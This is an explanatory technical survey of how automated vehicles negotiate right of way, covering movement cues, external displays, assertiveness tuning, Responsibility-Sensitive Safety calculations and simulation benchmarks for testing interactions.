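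A policy trained on exact positions needs some way to work from sensors. *Pictura* (2026) points out that few or no on-board sensors can supply the information earlier self-play policies used. *Pictura* and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) both run self-play with simplified camera views. Xiaomi instead used imitation learning with a program as the teacher, training a camera-based system to copy its first policy. Copying the program's routes gave a benchmark score of 93.6, slightly worse than the 93.9 from copying human drivers. But the program, unlike a recording of a human driver, can also show what it would do with a different destination, and adding such examples raised the score to 94.4.

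In Cornelisse and colleagues' simulator, copies of the policy can signal to each other only by how they move, so the policy cannot learn what a turned head or a wave means, and connecting cameras after training would not teach it.

PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is the company's own account of how it trains automated lorries. It calls driving "a rolling negotiation" and gives the example of a driver on a slip road who hesitates and then darts out. A lorry might drive for years without meeting a particular dangerous combination of such events, which is a good reason to practise in simulation but not evidence that simulated drivers hesitate and dart out as real ones do.

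Other companies still depend on human driving. According to Wang and colleagues, companies usually enter a new city by recording people driving there and retraining on the recordings, citing Waymo's human-driven data collection in Tokyo. They also report that large models from the British company Wayve can transfer without new recordings to cities that resemble those in their training data, but need new recordings where traffic patterns are distinctly different.

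Some newer systems are vision-language-action models, which use a single network to process camera images and text and produce a driving plan. Reasoning versions work through intermediate steps, sometimes in words, before choosing a path. At a narrow street, such a model might output text saying that an oncoming van has stopped to let it through. DriveZero's comparison includes several vision-language-action models, all trained on human driving. On a benchmark of recorded scenes, AutoVLA, which can adjust how much it reasons, scored 89.1, DriveVLA-W0 scored 90.2 and Qwen-Drive scored 90.7. DriveZero and the human drivers both scored 94.8.

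These scores come from a benchmark rather than deployed vehicles, and the other road users in it do not react to the tested vehicle, so the scores do not show whether reasoning helps with negotiation. A written explanation is also weak evidence by itself that the reasoning affected the driving, because the model might choose the same path whatever it wrote. Developers could check this by changing the text from "the van has stopped" to "the van is still coming", leaving the images the same, and seeing whether the planned path changes.

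## Signalling intention and choosing how assertively to drive

Other road users see only how an automated vehicle moves and any lights or messages it displays. A pedestrian at the kerb has a few seconds to work out whether it will stop. Its designers therefore have to decide how it will show its intention and how assertive it should be, meaning how readily it goes first when the order is not settled.

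### Showing intention by moving

Risto, Emmenegger and colleagues (2017) observed drivers and pedestrians at city junctions and concluded in *Human-Vehicle Interfaces* that the two groups coordinate largely through movement. Drivers sometimes move their vehicles in a particular way only to signal something, and the meaning depends on the road layout, the traffic and the local culture. Brown (2024), in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, names five elements of this communication: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. Drivers combine these to make and accept offers, show urgency and make requests.

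Stopping short of a crossing is one such gesture. It works because of how it changes the car's time gap, which the table shows for the earlier example of a car 20 metres from a crossing and travelling at 10 metres per second.

| Seconds since braking began | Holds speed | Brakes to stop at the crossing | Brakes to stop 5 metres short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 s | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| 1 | 1.0 s | 1.5 s | 1.75 s |
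| 2 | 0 s | 1.0 s | 2.0 s |
| 2.5 | Already past | 0.75 s | 3.25 s |

If the car stops exactly at the crossing, the time gap shrinks until the end, so the braking is hard to spot. If it stops five metres short, the gap never falls below 1.7 seconds and then grows, which only happens when a car is slowing down. To stop short, the car has to brake at 3.3 metres per second squared instead of 2.5, or start braking half a second earlier. Braking early also gives people longer to notice, because a car that starts to brake 50 metres away takes ten seconds to stop at the crossing, compared with four seconds from 20 metres.

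Position in the lane is a weaker signal. *External human–machine interfaces* (De Winter and Dodou, 2022) describes an experiment in which 1,104 people watched animations of a car that moved sideways as it approached. Movement towards the viewer suggested the car would stop, which matches how drivers behaved in the linked simulators described earlier, but the effect was small. Few people understood the movement as a message, and many thought the car was avoiding them or that the driver or the car had made an error.

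Edging forward usually means a driver wants to go. In another study that de Winter and Dodou describe, pedestrians could misread this movement when an automated car made it, because they did not know whether a person had made a mistake or a programmer had copied a human habit. Very small movements may have no effect. Lee and Domeyer report a simulator experiment in which a car braked briefly to signal its intention to drivers who were deciding whether to overtake. The braking did not change which gaps the drivers accepted or make them respond faster, perhaps because it was too slight to see on the simulator's screen.

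Stopping short has an advantage over these other cues because it is part of yielding, so the car still stops even if a pedestrian misses the signal.

### Stopped cars that might be yielding or stuck

A stop clearly offers others the right of way only if they can tell why the vehicle stopped. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) summarises a study by Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen. They analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos that enthusiasts filmed while riding in self-driving cars.

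In one video, a family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street with no crossing. The car slows, and the two adults wave it on. It stops beside them anyway and stays there for 11 seconds. When the family starts to cross, the car moves off too, and they jump back onto the pavement. Both sides yielded and then both went, which are the two bad outcomes in the junction table.

Choi, in *Self-driving vehicles fall short on understanding social interactions*, describes another video from the same study, in which a car with right of way at a junction let five others go first. According to Brown, the other drivers slowed down to let it go, but the software did not treat this as an offer.

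Brown and colleagues named this the halting problem. Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) later explain in *Walking with Robots* that the stop is only part of the problem, because other people can't tell whether the car is yielding to them, and it often moves off just as they do. The researchers also filmed cleaning robots in an airport for six hours and discuss the same pattern, in which a robot stops suddenly, people nearby stop in response, and nobody knows who should move.

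Slow decisions can cause these false starts even if both sides are willing to cooperate. Suppose a human driver at a four-way stop waits two seconds, decides that the automated car is yielding, and goes. If the car's planner also takes two seconds to decide that the human is yielding, both start together and brake. If both then wait another two seconds, the same thing happens again. Random waits would make this less likely. If each waits between one and four seconds and needs half a second to see the other start, they clash in about 31% of attempts instead of every time. Deciding sooner would help more, because the car would go before the human had time to interpret its wait as yielding.

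This pattern persisted in at least some vehicles. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown describes self-driving cars in the United States that wait a very long time at four-way stops, start at the same time as another car and then stop again. Hannah Pelikan, who films automated shuttle buses, argues that traffic has no "time-out mode" in which a vehicle can safely opt out. She says the vehicle should accelerate quickly if people make room for it.

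Two automated vehicles can also block each other. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis* (Deng and He, 2026) describes an incident recalled by a passenger in China, whose robotaxi met another coming the other way at a turn. Neither moved for what the passenger thought was ten or twenty minutes, while the screen showed only that there was a car ahead. One would expect this if each planner treated its own car as the follower.

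Videos like these show how a stand-off develops, but not how often one happens. People are more likely to upload a strange encounter than a dull one, and nobody counted the junctions where everything went smoothly. Brown reports that stopping was the cars' most common response to an unusual situation in the recordings. But the "unusual" situations included a driver who was slow to enter a four-way stop and a traffic cone slightly out of place, both of which are common in ordinary driving.

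### Hidden drivers and hesitant pedestrians

An automated car's empty driving seat might confuse people even if the car drives exactly as a human would. Researchers test this with the Wizard of Oz method, in which they hide a human driver so the car appears driverless. In one such experiment cited by de Winter and Dodou, pedestrians usually crossed without noticing anything unusual about the car and hardly changed how they walked.

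Lee and Domeyer review later experiments with similar results. At a junction with traffic lights, pedestrians and cyclists started to cross sooner in front of an apparently driverless turning car, and looked at it more often, but did not report feeling less safe. Only 18.7% correctly identified it as automated. In a study of cyclists, 30% noticed that nobody was driving, and 98% did when prompted. In another team's simulator study, drivers met cars programmed to move identically, some presented as automated and some as human-driven, and behaved the same towards both when overtaking.

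Studies tended to find differences in behaviour when people had been told about automated vehicles in advance, and often found none when they had not. This suggests that an empty driver's seat matters little when the car drives normally and people have no particular expectations. The finding may not apply to a well-known robotaxi brand, because most people in the junction experiment did not realise what they had met. Since a hidden human driver is still reading the pedestrians, the method tests how people respond to an empty seat, but not to the hesitations and odd stops that software may add.

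Few recordings of real automated vehicles are available. Elayan and Kontar (2025), in *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior*, used overhead video of four junctions with traffic lights in Washington, D.C. They looked for pedestrians who walked forward, slowed down and then sped up again while a vehicle turning left was within 15 metres. They found 23 such hesitations, 14 near human-driven vehicles and 9 near automated ones.

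In several of the nine cases, the pedestrian slowed as the automated vehicle entered the junction and kept slowing even though the vehicle made no sudden movement. Elayan and Kontar suggest that the vehicle's smooth speed gave no visible sign of yielding, while human drivers often slowed earlier and more noticeably near the stop line. This explanation fits the arithmetic of stopping short, but the same paper also reports that automated vehicles generally began to slow earlier than human drivers, so its measurements do not clearly support the explanation.

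The sample is also too small to show that automated vehicles make people hesitate more. The recordings contain 28 automated-vehicle tracks with at most four left turns each, so the nine hesitations occurred in no more than 112 turns. The paper gives no comparable rate for human drivers. The search rule would also count someone who slowed to look at a phone. Researchers could settle the question by counting every turn with a pedestrian present, for both kinds of vehicle, and comparing the shares that involved a hesitation.

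### What external displays add

Designers can also put a light or message on the outside of the vehicle. Researchers call this an external human–machine interface, or eHMI. By mid-2019 a survey had counted 70 designs, including light strips, projections on the road, smiles and moving eyes.

Displays help most when they give information that the car's movement does not yet show. In a virtual-reality experiment that de Winter and Dodou describe, people held down a button whenever they felt safe to cross. The car always started to brake 35 metres away, but its display changed at 50, 35 or 20 metres. People felt safe sooner with a display than without one, and the benefit was greatest when it changed at 50 metres, before the car had slowed. Of the 28 participants, 23 ranked having no display as the worst option.

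Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026), in *eHMI for All*, tested one design on 40 people who each took the roles of pedestrian, driver and cyclist in virtual reality. A cyan band around the automated car pulsed slowly when it was going to yield. People in all three roles felt safer, trusted the car more and found the situation less demanding. The effect on what they did was smaller:

| Role | Time before entering the road or junction, no display | With display |
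|---|---|---|
| Driver | 15.1 s | 13.8 s |
| Cyclist | 18.8 s | 20.2 s |
| Pedestrian | No significant difference | |

The drivers faced a deadlock at a German junction without signs, where three cars each had to give way to another. Saving 1.3 seconds there is a modest but real benefit. The cyclists had right of way over a turning car and took longer with the display, possibly because they spent more time looking at it. The experiment included only cars that yielded, so trusting the light was always the right choice. It can't show whether people would notice a car that was not going to stop.

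Several displays at once can cancel the benefit. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, had 45 people cross a virtual road with automated cars in two lanes. Some displays described the car ("Braking") and others instructed the pedestrian ("Walk"). With a display in one lane only, people waited less than with none. With displays in both lanes, they waited longer than with none and found the task slightly more demanding. (The paper's coefficients for the combination overstate this, because the separate benefit of each display offsets between two thirds and four fifths of the extra waiting.)

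The displays also drew attention away from the nearer car. When only the cars in the other lane had displays, the share of time people spent looking at those cars rose from 17% to 27% with instructions and 34% with descriptions. People made mistakes mainly when a car in the other lane signalled that it was yielding, and instructions misled them more often than descriptions did. "Walk" applies to only one lane but can sound like advice about the whole road. The same message can also confuse a group of waiting pedestrians, because each may think it is for them. The participants were all in their twenties and 35 of the 45 worked or studied in transport, so the public might well make more mistakes.

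A wrong message is even more dangerous. For the first 18 encounters in a virtual-reality study cited by de Winter and Dodou, a light strip correctly signalled that the car would stop. In the 19th, the strip lit up but the car kept going. Many people stepped onto the road, and some walked into the car. A real vehicle could produce the same error even with a working light if it signals that it will stop for one pedestrian but has not detected another standing closer.

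Lee and Domeyer report a similar test in which 3 of 31 people crossed unsafely when a car displayed a yielding message but did not yield, and none did when the car had no display. These numbers are weak evidence on their own, since zero unsafe crossings among 31 people is compatible with a true rate as high as 11%. The 19-encounter study is more important because it shows how people learn to stop checking the car when its display is usually right.

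The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published guidance on displays in 2018 and 2025. According to Lee and Domeyer, the guidance is that a display should match the vehicle's motion, should not advise other people what to do, and should use no more than three different messages. A display reading "Walk" breaks the second principle. The guidance is not law, and it leaves open whether vehicles need displays. Each country's vehicle regulations determine which lights a manufacturer may fit.

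### The dispute over whether vehicles need them

Opponents argue that displays are unnecessary. Drivers and pedestrians seldom signal explicitly today, and pedestrians often cannot see the driver's face, so they lose little when the driver's seat is empty. Risto and colleagues add that people may not see a light in bright conditions or may need to learn what it means, and that lights alone cannot coordinate several people at a busy junction. Field tests give these objections some support. In one trial in real traffic, pedestrians often did not notice the display.

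Supporters reply that movement can mislead people too. De Winter and Dodou cite an analysis of 56 crashes at European junctions in which vehicles hit pedestrians or cyclists. In 36 of them, the pedestrian or cyclist had seen the vehicle but misjudged what would happen, for example by assuming that the driver had seen them. A display could confirm that the car has detected someone, which its movement may not show until late. In one experiment, people stopped gesturing sooner when a simulated car responded to their hand gesture by displaying "I SEE YOU".

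Many people also say they want displays. Of 30 pedestrians who encountered an automated shuttle with a display in mixed traffic, 17 called the display necessary, 8 helpful but not necessary, and 5 unnecessary. But only 16 said it made the shuttle easier to understand or predict, so some of those who valued the display did not report this benefit.

The evidence favours limited use of displays, which seem most helpful when the car is going to yield but has not yet visibly slowed, or when it has stopped and nobody knows why. In the first case, the car could often brake earlier instead, and a pedestrian can trust braking more because it makes the car lose time and speed. In the second case, movement can't replace the display, because a car that is waiting for someone and a car that is stuck both stand still. A light that distinguished the two would address the halting problem directly, provided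 that the software could correctly identify which applied.

The timing of a message also affects other drivers. In a simulator study that Lee and Domeyer review, automated lorries displayed their status as they merged onto a motorway. Drivers who first saw the message at the start of the merge found the lorry harder to avoid and manoeuvred more abruptly. When the message appeared 300 metres earlier, drivers found the lorry easier to avoid.

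### Assertiveness as a setting

Engineers set a vehicle's assertiveness partly by choosing how much certainty its planner requires before the vehicle goes. In the earlier junction example, three braking readings were enough for car A to go. A more cautious planner that requires 99.9% certainty needs five. If the readings are half a second apart, the more cautious planner waits one second longer, and in that second B's driver may conclude that A is yielding and speed up.

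Waymo has openly made its cars more assertive. Bindley (2025) reported in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Wall Street Journal, 2 December) that the cars used to wait when they reached a stop sign at the same time as someone else. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told the newspaper that the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". Ludwick said this was necessary to expand the service in San Francisco's busy streets, because overly passive cars disrupt traffic.

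Ludwick gave the example of a delivery lorry blocking the lane. Traffic law forbids drivers to cross a double yellow line, but it also forbids them to obstruct traffic. A human driver would go round the lorry, and Waymo's cars now do too. A passenger who once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car told Bindley that she now takes Waymos to the city centre, which she used to avoid.

Other people complained, including a pedestrian who said that a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) had described the same behaviour six months earlier, in June. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo in September after it made an illegal U-turn in front of them. At a four-way stop with several lanes, another Waymo set off with the car beside it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without indicating. A resident also passed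 on a friend's account of a Waymo that slowed at a junction without quite stopping, though Waymo says its cars are designed to stop fully.

Of these complaints, the one about an illegal U-turn has nothing to do with negotiation. Setting off alongside a neighbouring car is a way of taking a turn, and human drivers do it routinely. Failing to indicate makes negotiation harder because other drivers use the signal, so it is not a sensible part of an assertive style.

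Moving off behind a pedestrian is the hardest case. Somebody walking at 1.4 metres per second takes five seconds to cross a seven-metre road. A car in the first lane saves 2.5 seconds if it starts when the person leaves that lane instead of waiting for them to reach the far kerb, but it has less room for error if they turn back for a dropped bag or a child. This behaviour isn't unique to Waymo's new style. In the Washington recordings, Elayan and Kontar counted 15 cases in which an automated vehicle entered a crossing while someone was still moving across it.

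The newspaper accounts show that people noticed a change, but not how often the cars now push ahead or whether anyone is at greater risk. Waymo could answer the first question by publishing how often its cars went first at four-way stops before and after the change, and how hard the other drivers braked.

Riders of more cautious robotaxis describe the opposite problem. Deng and He interviewed 18 people who had used robotaxis in Chinese cities, mostly Baidu's Apollo Go service. One said their car would not compete for lanes, so other drivers cut in front of it and it then drove very slowly. Another, in Wuhan, said their car kept braking hard when other vehicles changed lanes or overtook. A third wanted the cars to bend traffic rules slightly when it was safe for passengers.

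Passengers are not neutral judges of assertiveness, because they gain the time that a bolder car saves while people outside bear part of the risk and inconvenience. All 18 passengers were also under 30, and some of those interviewed valued the caution and felt safer than with a human driver. Still, both timid and aggressive styles cause problems for others. A timid car that brakes hard after every cut-in is bad for the people behind as well as those inside. In a simulator study reviewed by Lee and Domeyer, drivers near more aggressive automated cars followed at longer distances and kept closer to the edge of the road.

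### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A planner that weighs time against risk will accept some danger if doing so saves enough time, as the self-play example showed. Engineers can prevent this with hard limits that no time saving can override. The best-known set is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in 2017. It defines safe distances and how a car must respond when it no longer has them. One of its principles is that right of way is given, not taken, so a car with priority must still brake for a driver who ignores it.

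The rule for following another car assumes a bad but plausible sequence. The car ahead brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes some time to respond, and may even be accelerating in the meantime, then brakes at a rate it can be relied on to achieve. The minimum distance between them is

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² ÷ 2*b* − *w*² ÷ 2*B*,

where *v* is the speed of the car behind, *w* is the speed of the car ahead, *ρ* is the response time, *a* is the greatest acceleration during that time, *b* is the braking of the car behind and *B* is the hardest braking of the car ahead. If the result is negative, the minimum is zero.

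Suppose both cars travel at 15 metres per second, the response time is half a second, the acceleration is 2 metres per second squared, and the braking rates are 4 for the car behind and 8 for the car ahead.

1. During the response time, the car behind covers 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 metres, plus 0.25 metres because it is accelerating. Its speed reaches 16 metres per second.
2. It then needs 16² ÷ 8 = 32 metres to stop.
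3. The car ahead stops in 15² ÷ 16 = 14.1 metres.
4. The minimum distance is 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.1, or about 25.7 metres.

That is 1.7 seconds of travel, an ordinary following distance. Merging is harder because the car needs a safe distance in front and must leave one for the driver behind. If the same figures apply to both and the car is 4.5 metres long, it needs a space of about 56 metres, or 3.7 seconds. When the cars in the target lane are two seconds apart, the space between them is only 30 metres. A planner under this limit would have to wait for somebody to open another 26 metres, and in dense traffic the car's lane might end first.

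Keeping the distance is also difficult. If another driver cuts into the middle of a 25.7-metre gap, the new distance is 10.6 metres. Under RSS, the automated car must then brake at 4 metres per second squared until the distance is safe again. That takes about 0.8 seconds after the response time and cuts its speed from 15 to 11.7 metres per second. The space in front then starts to grow, which encourages another driver to cut in. The riders in China described much the same experience, although it is unclear from their accounts what rule those robotaxis follow.

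One reply is that the result depends heavily on the assumed figures.

| Change to the example | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 38.1 m |
| Car behind also brakes at 8 m/s² | 9.7 m |
| Both cars travel at 5 m/s | 5.7 m |

If every car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, the merge needs only 24 metres and fits into the two-second gap. But drivers cannot brake that hard on a wet road, and the person behind may need a second or more to react. Choosing these figures is therefore another way of choosing how assertively the car drives, and because they are explicit, a regulator could inspect or set them.

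Defenders of RSS can also point out that it still allows a car to negotiate. RSS requires a safe following distance only when two cars are also too close sideways. A car in the next lane may therefore indicate, match the traffic's speed and move towards the line while it is still a safe distance to the side, but it cannot complete the merge until the other driver has made room. The gap it needs also shrinks at lower speeds. At 5 metres per second the merge needs about 16 metres, so a driver who has left 10 metres has to open only 6 more.

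RSS guarantees that nobody crashes only if every road user obeys the rules and the assumptions hold. If someone else breaks the rules, a car that followed them can still be in a crash, though it would not be at fault under RSS. The car also has to detect other road users correctly, and a pedestrian may misread its movement even if it keeps a safe distance. Safe distances also don't determine who should go first, so two cars at an unmarked junction could wait for each other indefinitely without breaking any distance rule.

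## Testing interactions in simulation

At the unmarked junction, whether car A should go depends on how B's driver would respond. Suppose engineers have a recording in which A's human driver waited and B went first, and want to test a planner that would have crept forward instead. B's driver might have slowed down, sped up or failed to notice, but the recording shows only what happened when A waited. To simulate the encounter, the engineers have to supply B's response, and the planner's score depends on how they do it.

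In an open-loop test, the planner produces one fixed path, and engineers compare it with the path the human driver took. If going and waiting were both reasonable, the comparison still counts the one the driver didn't choose as an error. In a closed-loop test, the planner makes a new decision at every step as the scene changes, so engineers also have to choose how the other road users move, which an open-loop test doesn't require.

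### Where the other road users come from

The simplest method is log replay, in which the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested vehicle does. Replay can create collisions that would never happen on a road. If the tested vehicle stops earlier than the recorded driver did, the car behind keeps to its recorded path and drives into it. *Apollo World* (2026), a report on a simulator from the Chinese company Baidu, measured the effect with the driving software from Baidu's robotaxis. Collisions occurred in 7.7% of ordinary scenes with replayed traffic, compared with 1.1% when simulated drivers could respond.

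Log replay also hides real faults. A recorded driver who gave way will do so again even if the tested vehicle arrives late and hesitates, and one who went first will clear the junction on schedule, so two cars can never end up waiting for each other. The self-play policies that scored well in tests against replayed drivers therefore never faced a stand-off there.

Rule-based traffic responds to the tested vehicle, but by formula. In the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following another car, a driver's acceleration is

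*a*[1 − (*v*/*u*)⁴ − (*g*/*s*)²], where *g* = *s*₀ + *vT* + *v*Δ*v* ÷ 2√(*ab*).

Here *v* is the driver's speed, *u* the preferred speed, *s* the gap to the car ahead and *g* the desired gap. The desired gap depends on the minimum gap *s*₀, the preferred time gap *T*, the closing speed Δ*v*, the maximum acceleration *a* and the comfortable braking rate *b*.

Suppose a simulated driver is travelling at 15 metres per second, prefers 20, and can accelerate at up to 1 metre per second squared. The driver wants a gap of 2 metres plus the distance covered in 1.5 seconds, or 24.5 metres in total. If a car moves in 10 metres ahead at the same speed, the formula gives 1 − 0.32 − 6.0, so the driver instantly brakes at 5.3 metres per second squared. In the model's basic form, the driver responds only to the car directly ahead, and so does nothing while another car indicates and edges towards the line.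 A planner therefore gets no space in this traffic by asking for it, but always gets a prompt response by cutting in. Rahmani and colleagues note that such models reproduce overall traffic patterns but have difficulty capturing how much individual drivers vary.

Learned road users, such as those that SMART generates, can also respond to a car beside them, but their errors are harder to spot. In *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) explain that the recording vehicle often can't see what the drivers around it see. If a driver brakes for an obstacle hidden from the recording vehicle, the recording contains a stop with no visible cause, and a model trained on it learns to stop for no reason. At a simulated junction, such a stop looks like yielding, so the tested vehicle may go and get credit for recognizing an intention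 to yield that no real driver would have had.

To reduce such errors, Wang and colleagues ran a trained simulator many times from the same starting scenes, used rules to label its failures, and trained a second network to recognise them. This network then steered the simulator away from similar moves. Collisions fell by 31% and traffic violations by 33%.

Driving simulators and virtual reality let researchers observe people's responses instead of modeling them. But a simulated crash can't hurt anyone, and estimates of how much time participants would give up to avoid one ranged from a fraction of a second to more than the researchers could measure. The studies are also small, so they reveal common responses much better than rare ones. If 200 encounters produce no collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

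### Time to collision and post-encroachment time

Engineers also need to score encounters that don't end in a crash. One measure is time to collision, the time until two road users would collide if neither changed speed or direction. When one car follows another, it equals the gap divided by the closing speed, so a car that is 20 metres behind and 5 metres per second faster has a time to collision of four seconds. The measure is undefined if the two aren't on course to collide.

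Post-encroachment time is the gap between one road user leaving a shared space and the next entering it. Engineers can calculate it only after the encounter, because it is based on what the road users actually did.

Suppose vehicles A and B approach a junction at right angles, both at 10 metres per second. Their paths overlap in a square 2 metres across. A is 4.5 metres long and its front is 10 metres from the square, so it enters after 1 second and its rear leaves after 1.65 seconds.

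- If B's front is 21.5 metres from the square and B holds its speed, it enters after 2.15 seconds. The post-encroachment time is only 0.5 seconds, but the cars were never on course to touch, so time to collision never flags the encounter.
- If B's front is 15 metres away, B would reach the square after 1.5 seconds and hit A. The time to collision is therefore 1.5 seconds. If B now brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the collision course ends about a quarter of a second later, and B stops 2.5 metres short. If B then sets off and enters the square five seconds after the start, the post-encroachment time is a comfortable 3.35 seconds.

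Only post-encroachment time detects the near miss in the first case, and only time to collision shows that B had to brake firmly in the second.

### How a timid vehicle scores well

Both measures improve when a vehicle waits longer. Suppose an automated vehicle on a side road needs three seconds to cross a main road where cars pass at random, one every six seconds on average. If it waits for a gap of at least *τ* seconds and cars pass at an average rate of *λ* per second, its average wait is (e^(*λτ*) − 1 − *λτ*) ÷ *λ*.

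| Gap the vehicle insists on | Average wait | Post-encroachment time is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 2.8 s | 2 s |
| 8 s | 8.8 s | 5 s |
| 12 s | 26.3 s | 9 s |

The vehicle that waits for a 12-second gap has the best safety figures, but it keeps everyone behind it waiting nine times as long. Engineers can detect this delay with measures of progress, such as the time lost compared with a human driver in the same scene, the share of usable gaps the vehicle didn't take, and the share of encounters still unresolved when the simulation ends.

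Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, found a similar problem with simulated drivers. They wanted to make the drivers slower or more careful on request, and scored how strongly the drivers responded. An early version scored six times as high as the final one on the speed setting, but it did so by making 76% of the drivers stall. Two simple checks revealed this. One was the share of drivers who had stopped, and the other was average speed, which was 61% of the recorded average for the early version and 95% for the final one.

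Scoring a vehicle only on progress rewards the opposite fault, because the vehicle can save time by forcing others to brake. Courtesy measures record the effect on other people, such as the hardest braking the vehicle caused and the delay to the cars behind. They would also help interpret Baidu's result, in which simulated drivers who could respond prevented 87% of the collisions that occurred with replayed traffic in ordinary scenes. If those drivers only had to brake gently, the collisions were probably an artefact of replay, but if they had to make an emergency stop, they were making up for the robotaxi's mistake. The published collision rates don't distinguish between these cases.

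Baidu also penalized its simulated drivers for collisions during training. This cut the share that hit the tested vehicle from 0.32% to 0.07%, though their paths moved slightly further from the recorded ones. In normal use, a separate planner takes over any simulated driver whose next move would cause a collision, but Baidu turned this safeguard off for the test results it reports. Tests can't measure how the vehicle responds to other drivers' mistakes if the simulated drivers never make any.

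### The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge

The best-known test of simulated road users is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. Under the rules on Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, an entrant's simulator receives one second of recorded traffic and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. Each recording contains only one future, so Waymo uses the 32 simulated futures to estimate how probable the recorded one is. If a car almost stops in 24 of the 32 versions and also did so in the recording, Waymo gives its recorded speed a probability of about 75%.

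Waymo repeats this for ten features of each road user's behaviour and combines the results into one realism score. According to *TerraZero*, movement, such as speed and acceleration, counts for 20% of the score. Interaction, which includes collisions, distance to others and time to collision, counts for 45%. Staying on the road and obeying traffic lights count for the other 35%.

Waymo last gave awards in 2025. According to its *Challenges* page, it held no formal contest in 2026 but kept the leaderboards open. *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) compares its simulator with the leading entries. The table also includes two reference scores from Lu and colleagues, one for the recorded traffic itself and one for a program in which everyone keeps a constant velocity.

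| Simulator | Realism score |
|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 0.8330 |
| AutoWorld | 0.7865 |
| DecompGAIL | 0.7864 |
| SMART-R1 | 0.7858 |
| RLFTSim | 0.7857 |
| TrajTok | 0.7852 |
| CAT-K | 0.7846 |
| Constant velocity | 0.3985 |

The six simulators' scores are within 0.002 of each other, less than half a percent of the gap between the two reference points. Differences this small are a poor reason to choose one simulator over another. Developers have also begun to train simulators directly for the score. *RLFTSim* (2026) describes a simulator whose training reward is based on the challenge's own realism score, so a high score is weaker evidence that the simulator is realistic in ways the score doesn't measure.

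Simulated drivers that score higher for realism by this measure aren't necessarily more competent. Cornelisse and colleagues' imitation baseline scored 0.755, higher than their self-play policies that used a little human data, but it collided more and completed far fewer scenes. Wang and colleagues found that steering simulated drivers with hand-written rules reduced collisions from 4.7% to 4.2% but lowered realism from 0.765 to 0.761.

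The main limitation for testing how road users interact is that entrants also simulate the tested vehicle, and Waymo scores that vehicle by its similarity to the recording. The rules require the vehicle and the surrounding traffic to choose each move separately, so the traffic could in principle work with other driving software. But an entrant can train both parts on the same recordings. The simulated drivers then meet a vehicle that behaves much like the recorded ones, whereas a new planner may behave differently.

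Pourkeshavarz and colleagues tested this on another dataset by letting outside planners drive the vehicle. When AutoWorld controlled the vehicle and all other road users, its collision rate was 8.1%. The rate of collisions between the vehicle and simulated road users was 10.5% with a rule-based outside planner and 13.1% with a learned one. For Nexus, an earlier simulator, the rates were 34.5% and 38.3%, respectively.

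### ReactSim-Bench

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ReactSim-Bench*, published in June, built a benchmark around vehicles that depart from the recording. It tests simulators, not planners. They started from nuPlan, a public collection of more than 1,000 hours of driving, and prepared each scenario in four steps:

1. They picked recordings in which other vehicles were close to the automated vehicle.
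2. They ran a planner 16 times on each, after removing its route instructions and increasing its randomness so that it produced varied paths.
3. They used rules to discard paths that stayed close to the recording, left the road, broke physical limits, barely affected anyone or ran into stationary or slow cars.
4. They checked the remaining paths by hand and kept one that other drivers could reasonably cope with.

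This produced 2,636 scenarios, each with eight seconds to simulate. The vehicle mainly changes its timing in 937 of them, its sideways position in 900, and its direction in 799. The vehicle follows the chosen path whatever happens, and the simulator has to move the others around it.

Log replay led to a collision with the vehicle in 83% of scenarios, and to a collision or a time to collision below half a second in 98%. These rates are high because the researchers deliberately chose paths that would disturb the recorded traffic. Baidu's figure of 7.7% better indicates how often replay fails in ordinary scenes.

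The researchers then trained six simulators on the same data. MTR was designed to predict motion, and CTG and VBD use diffusion, which turns random noise into paths step by step. SMART, CATK and TrajTok choose movement tokens. A collision counts only if the simulated driver caused it, for example by hitting the automated vehicle with the front of their car. It doesn't count if the simulated car was stationary or the automated vehicle hit it from behind. An approach counts as risky if a simulated driver closes on the automated vehicle ahead and the time to collision falls below half a second.

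| Simulator | Collisions per 100 scenarios | Risky approaches per 100 scenarios | Acceleration or braking beyond 6 m/s² | Collisions per 100 when it also controls the vehicle | Average distance from recorded paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrajTok | 14.1 | 41.7 | 3.2% | 1.0 | 0.83 m |
| SMART | 14.2 | 39.8 | 9.7% | 1.3 | 0.80 m |
| CATK | 14.3 | 40.3 | 10.3% | 1.0 | 0.80 m |
| MTR | 14.6 | 58.2 | 0.6% | 7.8 | 2.55 m |
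| VBD | 22.8 | 47.1 | 0.01% | 8.2 | 1.16 m |
| CTG | 62.0 | 94.8 | 10.9% | 25.3 | 1.94 m |
| Log replay | 98.3 | 153.8 | 0.2% | – | – |

TrajTok had the fewest collisions, and SMART had the fewest risky approaches. All six simulators responded far better than log replay, but even the best had about one collision for every seven scenarios. The three token-based simulators had collision rates more than ten times as high as when they also controlled the vehicle. Part of the increase must come from the encounters, which the researchers chose for their difficulty.

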